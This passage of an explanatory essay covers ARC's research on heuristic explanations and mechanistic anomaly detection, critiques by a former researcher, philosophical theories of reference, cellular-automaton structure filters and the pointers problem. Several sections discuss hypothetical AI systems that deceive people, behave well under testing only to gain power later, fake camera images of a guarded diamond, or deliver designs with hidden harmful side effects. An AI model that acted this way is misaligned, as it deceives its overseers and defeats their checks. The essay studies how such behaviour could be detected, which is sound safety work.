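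The second bet is riskier, and Christiano gives it less than an even chance. One reason for caution is that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code except its outputs. A network's weights could in principle be just as uninformative. ARC therefore wants to watch the training process and record each piece of structure as it appears, instead of analysing the finished model. The scientists in the glider example could do this because they train the generative model themselves. It would be harder for a company that builds each new product on a model it trained years earlier.

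David Matolcsi is the former ARC researcher who expected false alarms whenever a robber used a slightly different drill. He worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he came to doubt the plan. ARC recommends the posts he wrote afterwards to readers who want to understand objections to its research.

Matolcsi worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the model. The language model GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of American political history, so an explanation of the network has to take the fact as given. But someone could also take it as given that a model behaves well when asked to. The explanation would then leave out what people wanted to know, such as whether the model behaves well only to gain power later. He saw no clear way to allow the first kind of assumption and forbid the second.

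He also doubts that a search would look for the right things. A model might encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without any theory that connects them. A search for deeper explanations could use up its compute working out a theory of gravity that the model doesn't contain, before finding why the model deceives people.

Explanations that rely on goals cause another difficulty. People expect to find food on a shop's shelves, usually knowing only that the staff are competent and want it there. Similarly, an explanation for the vault could be that the AI wants the cameras to show a diamond and is good at getting what it wants. That is equally true whether the AI guards the diamond or fakes the pictures. The AI could also hire people or build another AI to do the work, and an explanation might then refer only to the goals of those people or that other AI.

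ARC tried to make the problem easier by assuming a trusted but very slow model. The detector would only have to identify when a fast, untrusted model was about to disagree with the slow one, without running the slow one. Matolcsi thinks this helps very little. A chess program that searches every possible continuation and a neural network that plays well will often choose the same move, but he can't imagine which parts of the network would correspond to which parts of the search. He puts the chance that ARC's full plan works at about 0%, while his colleagues usually said 10–20%.

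### ARC's replies

One ARC researcher replied that the most promising goal was a theory of heuristic arguments good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. This goal was more limited than the full plan, but the researcher thought such a theory would probably be useful for something. The researcher considered false alarms one of the most serious objections. After further discussion, the researcher also conceded that any realistic use of the theory would have to address which facts to take as given, because every model worth worrying about learns from real data.

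By 2026, ARC no longer planned to take any purely computational fact as given. For example, a chess-playing network might be 96.2% less likely to beat a certain opponent after losing its queen. ARC now wants to derive such a figure from the two programs, more accurately than it could by playing the same number of games. It would take only facts about data from the outside world as given, preferably simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact that takes up a tiny part of a model, but "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so no sensible learning method would adopt it as a basic fact about the world.

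This is a better answer to the "Obama" objection than ARC had in 2025, because it replaces a distinction between two kinds of fact with a measurable preference. ARC also thinks it no longer has to decide which behaviours deserve an explanation. It now imagines one large explanation, with roughly as many parameters as the model, that grows during training. A separate program would use it to answer particular questions, spending more computing time when a question depended on details the explanation left out. ARC acknowledges that this makes the work more ambitious and moves the difficulty to an earlier stage. It agrees with Matolcsi about AI systems that build other AI systems, and offers no guarantee that the new ones would be safe. The replies don't include a way to decide whether an explanation captures a single case.

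### Estimates that compete with sampling

ARC's current plan is to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, without waiting for it to happen in a test, and then train the model until the estimate is low enough. This description comes from a post giving the personal view of "Mike", presumably Mike Winer, the only researcher of that name ARC lists.

The estimates have to be mechanistic, which ARC explains as never assuming that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. This matters because a deceptive model might behave well in every test and badly afterwards. For an example from number theory, suppose each number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and we want to estimate the average score. We check 1,000 numbers and find 520 scores of +1 and 480 of −1, a total of 40. If we estimate by sampling, we assume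 the rest are similar and get 40/1,000, or 0.04. If we estimate mechanistically, we start by assuming that the scores balance out and adjust only for the 1,000 we checked, which gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. The true average is very close to zero, so the mechanistic estimate is closer. If the scores had a hidden pattern, the mechanistic estimate could be very wrong until somebody supplied an argument that described the pattern.

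ARC's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any network design and any level of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over networks with random weights. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a survey of AI-safety research, summarises the goal in much the same way and estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time people work on it. ARC regards cumulant propagation as one of its best results so far. This method estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of network, more efficiently than sampling does when the inputs are random and normally distributed. It works by carrying the cumulants from each layer to the next.

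That result applies to random weights, and trained weights are far from random. ARC hopes to describe what training has added and give the description to the estimator as advice, much as an argument specifies which covariances cumulant propagation should track, but it is still unsure what form the advice should take. The game-playing program AlphaZero had no training data, so the rules of its games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights. A short program could therefore describe it completely, but would take a very long time to run. ARC's best guess is that useful advice would be a series of such programs, each longer and faster than the last, though it says it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example.

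Mechanistic anomaly detection, which would pick out gliders or detect a faked diamond, is now an optional part of the plan. ARC still sees it as a possible way to distinguish a world that looks good because it is good from one in which somebody has hacked the cameras. But nobody has stated the idea as a precise conjecture, and the post's author can't say how it would work. The work is "mostly on the back burner". Christiano still believes that good explanations would let people define an AI system's objectives by the causes of what they observe, which is the idea of the glider post. He hasn't developed it recently because he expects finding explanations to be harder. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time to matter, and thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

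## Must a thing have the usual origin to count?

ARC hopes that its repaired rule will accept a glider from a gun, because the glider's trip from A to B is ordinary even though its origin isn't. In the same post, ARC also judges whether gliders whose trip is unusual should count. In an appendix that applies the method to strawberries, an unusual origin often does rule a thing out. For instance, ARC concludes that an atom-for-atom copy of a strawberry is not a strawberry.

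### Gliders with an unusual trip

ARC rejects cases where a glider breaks up on debris and gives rise to a new glider, and probably also cases where the glider breaks up and recovers. It hopes to accept cases where the glider's path to B is clear only because machinery has cleared it.

ARC doesn't compare these cases with the gun's glider, but all four verdicts fit its general rule about A-B patterns, which requires that a glider pass through A and meet no debris.

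| Case | Glider at A? | Clear path to B? | ARC's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glider from a gun | Yes | Yes | Hopefully a glider |
| Glider with an escort | Yes | Yes, because machinery clears it | Hopefully a glider |
| Glider destroyed and replaced | Yes | No | Not a glider |
| Glider damaged and restored | Yes | No | Probably not a glider |

A gun gives a new reason for a glider to be at A, and an escort gives a new reason for the path to be clear, but in both cases there is still a glider at A and a clear path. When a glider hits debris, the path isn't clear, so B fires for a reason that the general rule doesn't cover.

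Whether the replaced glider fails depends on whether collisions like the one that replaced it cause more of the training correlation than an argument may leave out. It doesn't fail just for being a different glider, because the detector doesn't test whether a glider is still the same one, and even an undisturbed glider has left all its original cells by step 8. ARC applies this reasoning only to the restored glider, though the rule isn't limited to that case.

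ARC also allows that many kinds of crash might spare a glider for some systematic reason, without changing its travel time. Suppose fifty kinds of crash each produced 0.01% of the correlation, for a total of 0.5%. An argument may leave out only 0.1%. If the fifty had nothing in common, an argument could leave out any one of them and still explain 99.99%, so the detector would flag all fifty. But if a single general fact explained them all, an argument that left out this fact would lose the whole 0.5%. The restored gliders would then count, as long as arguments couldn't split the general fact into special cases.

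The replaced glider is harder to reject than it looks, because it is a common cause of both readings. It set off A, and its collision produced the glider that set off B. To reject this case, ARC needs an argument that describes the collision, which explains why B fired, but leaves out what such collisions contribute to the correlation. A machine that triggers B only after A fires raises the same difficulty.

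### Five strawberries

Yudkowsky's strawberry example showed how a label can attach to the wrong link in a chain of events. He also discusses the problem of getting a very capable AI to put a strawberry on a plate. ARC thinks that its method, if it works, should solve this problem directly. People could check whether a plan would put a real strawberry on the plate, even if the plan included a military campaign to defend a convoy carrying the last surviving strawberry. The check should still work if an equally complicated plan could deliver a strawberry that no human would recognize as fake.

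People can't define a strawberry in terms of atoms, but they have noticed that observations of its shape, red colour, green stem, seeds and flavour go together. ARC treats this correlation as it treated the A-B correlation. An object counts as a strawberry if it produces these observations and every argument that explains 99.9999% of their correlation in training also captures the observations in this case.

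ARC imagines a model that has a probability distribution over starting states of the world and applies detailed physics to them. To describe the world well, the distribution has to reflect that supermarkets contain objects with all the physical properties of strawberries. These properties usually last, and they produce the observations. For example, the pigments reflect red light. The distribution also has to include strawberry seeds, whose genes occur together and produce the right properties as the plants grow. In the usual explanation, then, the properties occur together because of ancestry or the starting distribution, stay together because ordinary objects are stable, and produce what people see and taste.

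ARC's verdict on an unusual strawberry depends on where the strawberry departs from this chain. If a laboratory in New Jersey made an object that exactly imitated the look and flavour of a strawberry, ARC wouldn't count it as one, because the observations don't come from the physical properties of strawberries, and an argument can explain the training data without mentioning that people sometimes make imitations. This reasoning holds only if the tests are strict enough that very few fakes passed them in training, about one in a million at ARC's threshold.

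An atom-for-atom replica has the physical properties of a strawberry, and those properties produce the observations in the usual way. ARC rejects the replica because the properties occur together for an unusual reason. Someone could have copied some parts of the original and not others, so the correlation comes from facts about the copying machine.

The verdict is the same for a berry grown from a synthesised genome. Somebody sequences a strawberry, builds an identical genome, grows the plant and picks the fruit. The genes produce the berry through normal biology, but they occur together because of sequencing and synthesis. An argument can explain 99.9999% of the correlation in training without describing sequencing or synthesis.

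A strawberry that a robot picks from a field does count. It grew in the usual way and kept its properties while the robot moved it. If no robot had ever picked strawberries before, counting it would require the same repair as the glider gun does, because the usual account of how a strawberry gets in front of a camera involves human pickers.

The robot might also smash the berry in transit and carefully rebuild it to look like new. ARC says the rebuilt berry isn't a strawberry, because the rebuilding, rather than the ordinary stability of objects, preserved its properties, but ARC is less firm here than elsewhere. Ideally, the rebuilt berry should count if and only if the smashed one would have, and ARC leaves that for people to decide.

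Christiano first thought the verdict on the replica was a bug. He now thinks it is "exactly the right behavior". If he asked an AI to move him somewhere, he wouldn't want it to kill him and create a perfect copy there, even if the AI knew that his atoms were constantly changing. One reader disagreed, replying that the copy would be acceptable because a person is an information system.

Christiano used to think that "strawberry" refers to a configuration of atoms that behaves like a strawberry. He now looks for whatever in the model produces the correlation. That could be the strawberries in the starting distribution or the evolutionary history that strawberries share, and a perfect copy preserves neither.

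This verdict has an odd consequence for a later version of Yudkowsky's task, in which the AI has to make two strawberries that are identical down to the cellular level but not the molecular level. If the AI used a copying machine, the results might match perfectly without being strawberries in ARC's sense. ARC thinks it could define "identical down to the cellular level" with more work, but considers delivering one real strawberry more important.

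### Why accept the gun's glider and reject the replica?

The gun's glider and the replica look like the same kind of case. Each has the structure and behavior of the usual thing but came from an unusual source. ARC doesn't compare the two verdicts, so the explanation below is an analysis of ARC's rules, not a position ARC has taken.

The contrast comes partly from a difference in the rules. The strawberry appendix gives the original rule, under which the gun's glider would fail too. The repaired rule is limited to arguments that also explain each separate reading in the new case. The gun's glider should pass under that rule. The replica probably still fails, because the two correlations need different kinds of explanation.

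The scientists in the Game of Life want to explain why one reading follows another, and a glider links the two. If we remove any one of the five live cells from a glider in its step 0 shape, the remaining four, in an otherwise empty grid, either die out or settle into patterns that stay in place, so B never fires. To explain why B fired, we therefore have to describe the whole glider, which is enough to produce the A-B pattern.

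People who look at a strawberry want to explain why its redness, seeds and flavour go together. These depend on different parts of the berry, so it could lack its pigment and still taste the same. An argument about the replica can include "the machine copied the pigment, so the berry looks red" and "the machine copied the sugars, so the berry tastes sweet" but leave out the fact that such machines copy both together. That argument explains each observation but not their correlation, so the repaired rule flags the replica. The rule should flag the berry from the synthesised genome for the same reason, since someone could have synthesised only some of the genes.

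Diamonds resemble gliders in this respect. A diamond's hardness and the way it bends light and conducts heat all come from the same lattice of carbon atoms, so explaining one of these properties by describing the lattice provides much of what is needed to explain the others. By this reasoning, a laboratory-grown diamond should count as a diamond. A jeweller might accept that, but the owner of the SmartVault would presumably object if a robber replaced the original with an equally good laboratory-grown one.

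One weak point in the explanation is the copying machine. If the machine can copy only whole objects, using it to explain the berry's colour already explains the berry's flavour, and the replica starts to resemble the gun's glider.

A more serious weakness is that the verdict depends on which correlation people choose. Suppose they notice that an object with all the strawberry properties at noon nearly always still has them at one o'clock. This happens because objects keep their properties when nothing disturbs them, which is as true of a replica as of a berry from a farm. The object on the plate connects the two readings, so the replica should count by this test. The verdict on a glider can also change. Scientists with a sensor on every cell might ask why the five cells of a glider occur together so often. If the glider has just left a gun, the gun explains why its cells occur together,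 and a detector based on that question could reject the glider.

Under ARC's method, whether origin matters depends on which regularities people choose to explain, and ordinary observers would use several kinds at once. ARC expects extra relationships to narrow down what people mean, but these examples pick out different links in the chain. If people require only some regularities to have their usual explanation, they have to say which ones, and requiring it of all of them excludes the replica and perhaps some of the gun's gliders.

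### Which link in the chain is a thought about?

Philosophers have long asked a similar question about minds. When someone sees a dog, light from the dog forms an image on the retina, signals travel to the brain, and the person thinks of a dog. The image on the retina also caused the thought, so why is the thought about the dog rather than the image? According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, no answer is generally accepted. ARC's post doesn't mention this debate.

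Others have connected it with AI. In a dialogue on LessWrong, *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, John and Steve discuss interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models. John thinks most interpretability work ignores a standard difficulty about representation, which is how an internal state can be wrong about the world. A commenter suggested a practical test. To judge whether somebody has correctly identified a horse by their own standards, we can look at what they predict, such as how the object will look from another angle or react to a carrot. The gun's glider and the replica would both pass this test, since they behave as anyone would expect a glider or a strawberry to.

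Philosophers usually take on a stricter task than ARC's. They want to explain how a thought comes to be about anything, without relying on anyone's intentions or on existing meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a recurring problem in which theories assume the meaning they are supposed to explain. ARC's scientists already have words and intentions, and can use them to decide what to explain. Some objections that would defeat a theory of the mind therefore matter less for a glider detector.

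### Several routes to one cause

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, described the content of a signal as the condition at its source on which the signal's properties depend in a lawful way. But a signal can depend on several conditions along one chain. Dretske later gave the example of ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets follow magnetic north, which leads the bacteria down into sediment with little oxygen, where they can survive. A person with a bar magnet can lead them upward, where they die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that it isn't clear that the magnets misrepresent anything in this case. They point away from the low-oxygen sediment but still match the local magnetic field, and evolution plausibly selected them for tracking both.

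Dretske looked for an answer in creatures that can detect the same thing in more than one way. The philosopher Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, illustrates this with a kangaroo rat that detects rattlesnakes by sight and by sound. The image and the sound each activate the same state in the rat's brain, so the state can't be about either one in particular, but both come from the snake. ARC's use of two sensors is very similar.

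Dretske rejected the suggestion that the rat's state is about "this image or that sound". He argued that the rat can learn new signs of a snake, such as a smell, so no fixed list covers everything that activates the state. Loewer, another philosopher, pointed out that the list is complete once the rat dies and stops learning. Garson answers that the function of the rat's learning mechanism has always been to respond to whatever signs the rat happens to learn, not to a particular list. According to the 2022 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), it remains controversial whether learning solves the problem.

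When a gun produces the glider, Dretske's argument excludes causes that are too close, such as the reading of a single sensor, but ARC also has to exclude causes that are too far back. Extra routes don't help with that, because whatever produced the glider lies on every route. Philosophers have also discussed this "far-out" version of the problem. Peter Schulte imagines insects that turn red when they eat potassium, and toads that evolved to snap at red insects because they need potassium. The toad's brain state might be about a red speck or about something rich in potassium. Schulte chooses the red speck because it is the more immediate cause, much as ARC chooses the latest common cause. His choice would favour the glider over the gun. It would also let the replica count, because the object on the plate is a more immediate cause of what people see than the object's history.

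Garson doesn't think the toad example concerns distance, since redness and potassium are properties of the same insect. Even if he is right, his reply doesn't apply to ARC's problem, because a gun and a glider are separate things and the scientists have to decide how far back in the causal chain to go.

Dretske's theory doesn't clearly decide the case of the replica. He held that a state is about whatever it has the function of indicating. If every strawberry in training had both the usual atoms and the usual ancestry, the state could have acquired the function of indicating either. He also held that a signal indicates a condition only if the condition is certain given the signal, at least in suitable circumstances. By ARC's figures, coincidences cause about 2% of A-B patterns, so an A-B pattern alone would not indicate a glider.

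Ruth Millikan starts instead from how a signal is used. When a frog sees something small, dark and moving, it darts out its tongue. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Millikan's theory, the frog's signal is about food, rather than light or retinal images, because darting out the tongue fed the frog's ancestors only when food was there. By this standard, a gun's glider should count for anyone who wants gliders for what they do at B, and a replica should count for anyone who wants to eat a strawberry, though the replica might not count for a botanist who wants to trace the plant's ancestry. The worry about Millikan's theory is that the frog's ancestors also needed oxygen and gravity, and the signal presumably isn't about those.

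### Dogs, foxes and jade

Jerry Fodor proposed a test based on which causes depend on which. A fox in poor light can make someone think of a dog, but only because dogs can do so. If dogs stopped causing the thought, foxes would stop as well. If foxes stopped, perhaps because the person had learned to recognise them, dogs would continue to cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three conditions under which a mental symbol means X:

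- It is a law that Xs cause the symbol.
- If other things cause the symbol, they do so only because Xs do, and Xs don't depend on them in the same way.
- The dependence holds at every moment and isn't just a matter of history.

The history condition deals with cases such as Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but salivation isn't a thought about food.

Critics have found causes that the test doesn't handle. An electrode in the brain might produce the symbol directly, whether or not dogs could. Under the test, if dogs caused the symbol through a single type of retinal image, the symbol would mean the image. Changing how dogs look would stop them from causing the symbol, but the image would still cause it, so the link from dogs would depend on the link from the image and not the other way round. A deeper objection is that nobody has explained why foxes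 should cause the symbol only because dogs do. The natural answer is that the person knows what "dog" means and mistakes the fox for a dog, but Fodor needed an account that didn't assume any meanings.

The test works well for deliberate fakes. A machine built to make the scientists report a glider succeeds by imitating what gliders do to the sensors, so it depends on gliders and not the other way around. The gun's glider is a harder case for the test. By the time it reaches A it is identical to any other glider, so it couldn't stop causing reports unless ordinary gliders stopped too.

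People once had the same difficulty with jadeite and nephrite, two minerals they couldn't tell apart and called jade. If one stopped causing the thought "jade", so would the other. On Fodor's test, the thought can't mean jadeite alone or nephrite alone, because each mineral's link to the thought depends on the other's. It can't mean jade in general either, because breaking the link from either mineral would break the link from jade. By the same reasoning, "glider" would mean neither gliders from random cells nor gliders of every origin. The test therefore supports neither counting the gun's glider nor requiring the usual origin. The same applies to a perfect replica of a strawberry, because nobody can distinguish it from the original.

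### A second observer, and Swampman

Donald Davidson argued that two people together can determine what their responses are about, which one person alone cannot do. Suppose a child and a teacher both respond to a table, and each notices the other's response. If we trace the causes of both responses back, the causal chains meet at the table, beyond either person's eyes. Davidson called this triangulation. ARC says that its two sensors "triangulate" gliders, but doesn't mention Davidson. Its sensors also don't respond to each other, and Davidson considered that interaction essential.

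The lines in Davidson's example have earlier points in common, such as the carpenter who made the table and the tree that supplied the wood. This is a serious objection to the claim that the lines alone pick out the table. If we stop at the most recent shared cause, the gun's glider counts, and so does a replica of a strawberry on a table in front of both people.

In 1987 Davidson imagined Swampman, a replica of himself formed when particles collide by accident. Swampman is at first physically identical to Davidson, and friends and family can't tell the difference. But on Davidson's own theory, the content of a thought depends on the thinker's history. Swampman has no history, so he has no ideas or beliefs about anything. Teleological theories, which base content on what evolution or learning selected a state for, have the same result. Many people find this conclusion very hard to accept.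 *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey in which the author's colleagues gave it as their main reason for rejecting such theories.

Defenders reply that intuitions about such a strange case may be unreliable. Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that assembles a copy of his old car, except that the needle of the fuel gauge doesn't track the fuel level. We might call the gauge broken, but nobody designed it to measure anything. Defenders also argue that belonging to some kinds depends partly on history, as with offspring and species, which biologists already use.

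Opponents think that science should classify things by what they can do, and that Swampman's kidneys can do everything Davidson's can. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes as a drawback that this approach would count Swampman's kidneys as kidneys but not the failing kidneys of people on dialysis.

Swampman concerns the history of a thinker, while ARC's cases concern the history of the thing people think about. Swampman also came about by chance, whereas a machine copied the strawberry. Davidson's theory therefore doesn't directly settle whether the gun's glider or the replica counts. The idea of historical kinds does suggest another way to reconcile the two cases: "strawberry" may refer to the fruit of a plant with a certain ancestry, which would exclude even an exact replica, while "glider" may refer to a moving pattern, which would include a gun's glider.

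This approach doesn't reproduce all of ARC's judgments. The berry from the synthesised genome owes its genes to a real strawberry and that strawberry's ancestors, so someone could reasonably call it a descendant, but ARC rejects it. The approach also assumes that people have already decided which words refer to historical kinds.

### Naming a sample

The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam applied similar ideas to words. They argued that a word such as "tiger" can get its reference from samples. Somebody names the animals in front of them, and later speakers inherit the reference even if they know very little about tigers. But a tiger is also a cat, a mammal and a predator, and the animal that prompted the name was all of these. Philosophers call this the "qua problem", after the Latin for "as", because it isn't clear whether the speaker named the animal as a tiger, as a cat or as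 something else.

Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny concluded that the speaker also needs some general description in mind. This weakens one of the main attractions of causal theories, that people could refer to things they knew hardly anything about. It also raises the question of what happens when the description is wrong.

ARC's scientists face the qua problem with gliders because their samples fit both "glider" and "glider that formed from random cells". Their guess that an object travels from A to B can serve as the description that settles which one they mean, and a glider made by a gun fits it. With strawberries, people might mean "the same kind of matter as these samples" or "fruit from the same kind of plant". A replica fits only the first description, because no plant produced it.

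Putnam's account of water offers a way to choose between such descriptions. Many philosophers accept that "water" already referred to H₂O in 1700, before anybody knew its composition, because people used the word to mean whatever had the hidden nature that explained water's familiar properties. For a strawberry, either composition or ancestry could be that hidden nature. If it is composition, which explains why this particular berry is red and sweet, then the replica is a strawberry. The replica isn't one if the hidden nature is ancestry, which explains why redness and sweetness occur together in so many berries.

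## Could a glider be found by its pattern or its statistics instead?

A glider is easy to describe because it always consists of five live cells in one of sixteen arrangements. A program could search the grid for those arrangements, regardless of where the cells came from. It would identify a gun's gliders without any arguments, thresholds or second sensor.

### Searching for the five cells

After finding a match, the program should also check that the same shape reappears four steps later, one cell further along the diagonal, to exclude patterns that break up first. In a random starting grid with 10% of cells alive, about one three-by-three box in 9,500 matches a glider exactly. In roughly four out of five of these matches, at least one of the sixteen cells around the box is also alive and may break up the pattern before it moves.

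With that check, the program can follow a glider from sensor A to sensor B, and it handles most of ARC's difficult cases well. It rejects two unrelated gliders because neither travels all the way from A to B. If debris destroys a glider and a new one replaces it, the program detects the gap.

The scientists can't write this program, because they don't know about the five cells. The program also needs a model that stores individual cells, as ARC's does. A trained network might instead spread one cell over thousands of numbers, or pack many cells into one number. It could also save computation in empty regions by storing a glider as a position, a direction and a shape, and moving the position by one cell every four steps. This would predict the sensors equally well, but a search for five live cells would find nothing. The same network might switch to individual cells when a glider came close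 to debris, so a complete definition would have to cover both formats.

Someone could train a decoder that reconstructs the grid from the network's internal state and then search the reconstruction for gliders. But training a decoder requires examples of real grids, and the scientists have only ever seen two cells.

### Filters that need no description of a glider

Researchers have also developed ways to find moving structures without knowing their shape. They have mostly tested these methods on elementary cellular automata, which are single rows of cells where each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, each identified by a number. Rule 110 produces gliders that move across a repeating background. Rules 18 and 146 produce domain walls, which are wandering boundaries between regions whose patterns are out of step.

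*Automatic Filters for the Detection of Coherent Structure in Spatiotemporal Systems* (Shalizi, Haslinger and colleagues, 2005) introduced two such filters. One, local sensitivity, measures how much the future would change if the cells at a given place were different. The program tries every possible setting of a small patch of cells and runs the automaton forward from each one, typically for ten steps. At each step it counts the cells that differ from the original run and divides by the number that could have differed. The average of these fractions is the score, which lies between 0 and 1.

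Local statistical complexity measures how much of the past matters for predicting the future. For each point, the program records the earlier cells that could have influenced it, called its past light cone, and the later cells that it could influence. It then groups together all pasts that give the same probabilities for the future. Each group is a causal state, and the score of a point in state s is

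C = −log₂ P(s).

A state that occurs at half of all points scores 1 bit, and one that occurs at one point in 1,000 scores about 10 bits. A repeating background consists of a few common states, so the rarer states that make up a glider stand out.

Lizier, Prokopenko and Zomaya (2008), in *Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems*, instead measured how much a neighbour helps to predict a cell's next state once the cell's own last k states are known:

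t = log₂ [ P(next state | own last k states, neighbour) / P(next state | own last k states) ].

They call this local transfer entropy. A more complete version also takes the cell's other neighbour as known. At one point in a rule 110 glider, given the cell's last six states and its right-hand neighbour, the cell's next state had a probability of 3.8%. Adding the left-hand neighbour raised this to 100%, so the transfer from the left was log₂(1/0.038), or 4.7 bits. At a similar point in the background, the probability rose from 96% to 100%, a transfer of about 0.06 bits. This faint signal indicates that no glider is coming. *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation* (2008) confirms that backgrounds around gliders carry this signal, whereas an endless repeating background transfers nothing.

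The length of the memory matters. Lizier and colleagues ran each rule on 10,000 cells for 600 steps, after discarding the first 30. With k = 1, the measure didn't separate rule 110's gliders from the background any better than the raw picture did. The gliders stood out once k reached 6. The results of the three filters compare as follows:

| Rule | Contains | Sensitivity | Complexity | Transfer entropy |
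|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 and 54 | Gliders | High at gliders | High at gliders | High at gliders |
| 146 | Domain walls | Low at walls | High at walls | High at walls |
| 18 | Domain walls | Not tested | Not tested | High at walls |
| 22 | No known structure | Nearly uniform | No walls found | High in many places, with no pattern |

Rules 22 and 146 look almost identical, so the filters detect real structure that people would miss. But the filters don't all measure the same thing. In rule 110, sensitivity and complexity both pick out gliders, yet the correlation between their scores across the whole grid was only 0.014. The walls in rule 146 have low sensitivity because the regions on either side determine where they go.

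### Would the filters accept a gun's glider?

None of these tests used the Game of Life, but the definitions suggest that neither measure would distinguish a gun's glider from other gliders. Sensitivity depends only on the future, so a gun's glider should score the same as any other glider in the same surroundings. Complexity goes back only a few steps, three in most of the tests. Once a glider is far from the gun, its recent past is the same as any other glider's, so it should belong to the same causal states. After that, guns could affect its score only indirectly, by making gliders so common that these causal states were no longer rare, which would lower every glider's score.

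Transfer entropy depends on how much of a cell's own past is included in its memory. Lizier and colleagues regard an unlimited memory as the most correct choice, because it removes anything that the cell's past could have predicted. For this reason, a structure that repeats without moving disappeared from their plot of rule 110 when they increased the memory length, k, to 16. The same should happen to some gliders. If a gun releases a glider every 30 steps, and the memory is long enough to include two or three earlier gliders, the past of a cell in their path is enough to predict the next one. The gun's first gliders should therefore stand out and the later ones fade, although they all have the same cells and motion.

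None of the filters distinguishes a glider from other moving structures. They highlight all of the several kinds of glider in Rule 110, as well as the domain walls in other rules. In the Game of Life, they would probably also highlight larger moving patterns, active debris and the gun. Transfer entropy gives a separate score for each direction, which would narrow the choice. Causal states could also provide a signature for each kind of object, but someone would have to decide which signature was the glider's. Shalizi and colleagues left open whether causal states could formally define "particle" in more than one dimension.

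Two dimensions also make the calculations much harder. In an elementary automaton, a past light cone going back three steps is seven cells wide at its base. The rule determines everything above the base, so at most 2⁷ = 128 such cones are possible. In the Game of Life, the base would be a square of 49 cells, which allows about 560 trillion cones. The 2005 tests included only one two-dimensional automaton, whose cells have four possible colours and form rotating spirals. Shalizi and colleagues calculated its complexity from only one step back. Calculating sensitivity was also slow, because a patch of nine cells with four possible colours each can change in 262,143 ways.

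To use a filter, the scientists also have to know which cells are neighbours. The numbers inside a trained network aren't arranged in a grid, and Lizier and colleagues warn that if you measure transfer from something that doesn't directly influence a cell, you can mistake correlation for transfer. Even with that problem solved, the filter would highlight many objects, and the scientists would still need to work out which of them their word "glider" refers to.

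### When a word may refer to nothing

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) argues that the same difficulty affects everything people value. In one example, an AI system learns what people want by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. One world contains a genocide in a remote country, but it doesn't appear in the pictures, so people rank that world as highly as a peaceful one. In another world, mass graves appear on the news, and people rank it low. The system may conclude that people want genocides to stay out of the news.

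The system has learned what affects people's estimates, whereas people care about what actually happens. Wentworth describes a person as having a model of the world and preferring some outcomes to others. Most variables in the model, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, are latent, meaning the person has to infer them from what they see and hear. People's preferences depend on the true values of these variables, including some they will never find out, such as whether a stranger is happy.

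But "true value" has a clear meaning only inside the person's model. Someone might want ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, no fact about the world corresponds to that wish. An AI system that adopts the person's model may predict the world badly, but a better model may have no variables that match the person's. The pointers problem is to find which variables in the world or in another model, if any, correspond to a person's latent variables, and to define "correspond".

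For the scientists, "glider" is a latent variable of this kind. They guessed that an object travels from A to B, and the guess happens to be right. If a hidden timer had set off A and then B 100 steps later, the readings could have been the same, but no object would have travelled between them. In that case, a good method should report that it can't find a glider instead of returning the timer.

Wentworth is optimistic about ordinary concepts. Trees are a pattern that occurs in many places, and we can learn something about other trees by examining one. An alien with a very different model of the world could notice this too, because the pattern is useful for prediction.

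One commenter, Richard, doubted that this is hard for an advanced AI, since it would understand English words and could find the matching concept in its own model. Wentworth replied that even if the concept exists somewhere in the AI, the developers still have to know which variables represent it, or have some other way to make the AI's training depend on it. Suppose they train an AI to get a button pressed as often as possible, and promise to press it in return for the design of a fusion power plant. The AI may know exactly what they want and still give them a design whose side effects they won't notice until after they press the button. Another commenter, Adam, wasn't convinced that the AI would understand the words, since successive theories in physics have used "gravity" for different things. In the glider example, Richard's suggestion fails at the first step, because the model is trained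 only on two streams of bits and never on English.

Another commenter thought that people's own preferences should decide what happens when a concept doesn't fit the world. For example, someone who bases all their values on pleasing their ancestors' spirits might stop believing in spirits. They could then give up those values, keep them for other reasons, or reinterpret "pleasing one's ancestors" more loosely. The commenter thought an AI should learn how people want to make such choices rather than impose a translation on them. Wentworth agreed that this matters where no correspondence exists, but he expected that a general method for finding correspondences was possible, as long as it could report an error in cases like the spirits.

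A reviewer of the post suggested a formal way to build the translation in. The person starts with a loose, basic picture of the world, in which their values are defined. Every more detailed theory they consider must include a map from its states back to that picture. They can then learn which theory is true without losing track of what they value. The map serves the same purpose as the function c in Christiano's earlier formula, which translates the machine's histories into human ones. The proposal is for a learner that already has such maps, so it doesn't show how to find one for a network trained without them.

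The discussion has also been hard to follow because people use "the pointers problem" to mean different things. A later post, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, tries to separate several related issues that readers had confused.

### Variables that another model must contain

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two reasoners, Alice and Bob, whose models make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's latent variable determines hers, whatever model Bob uses.

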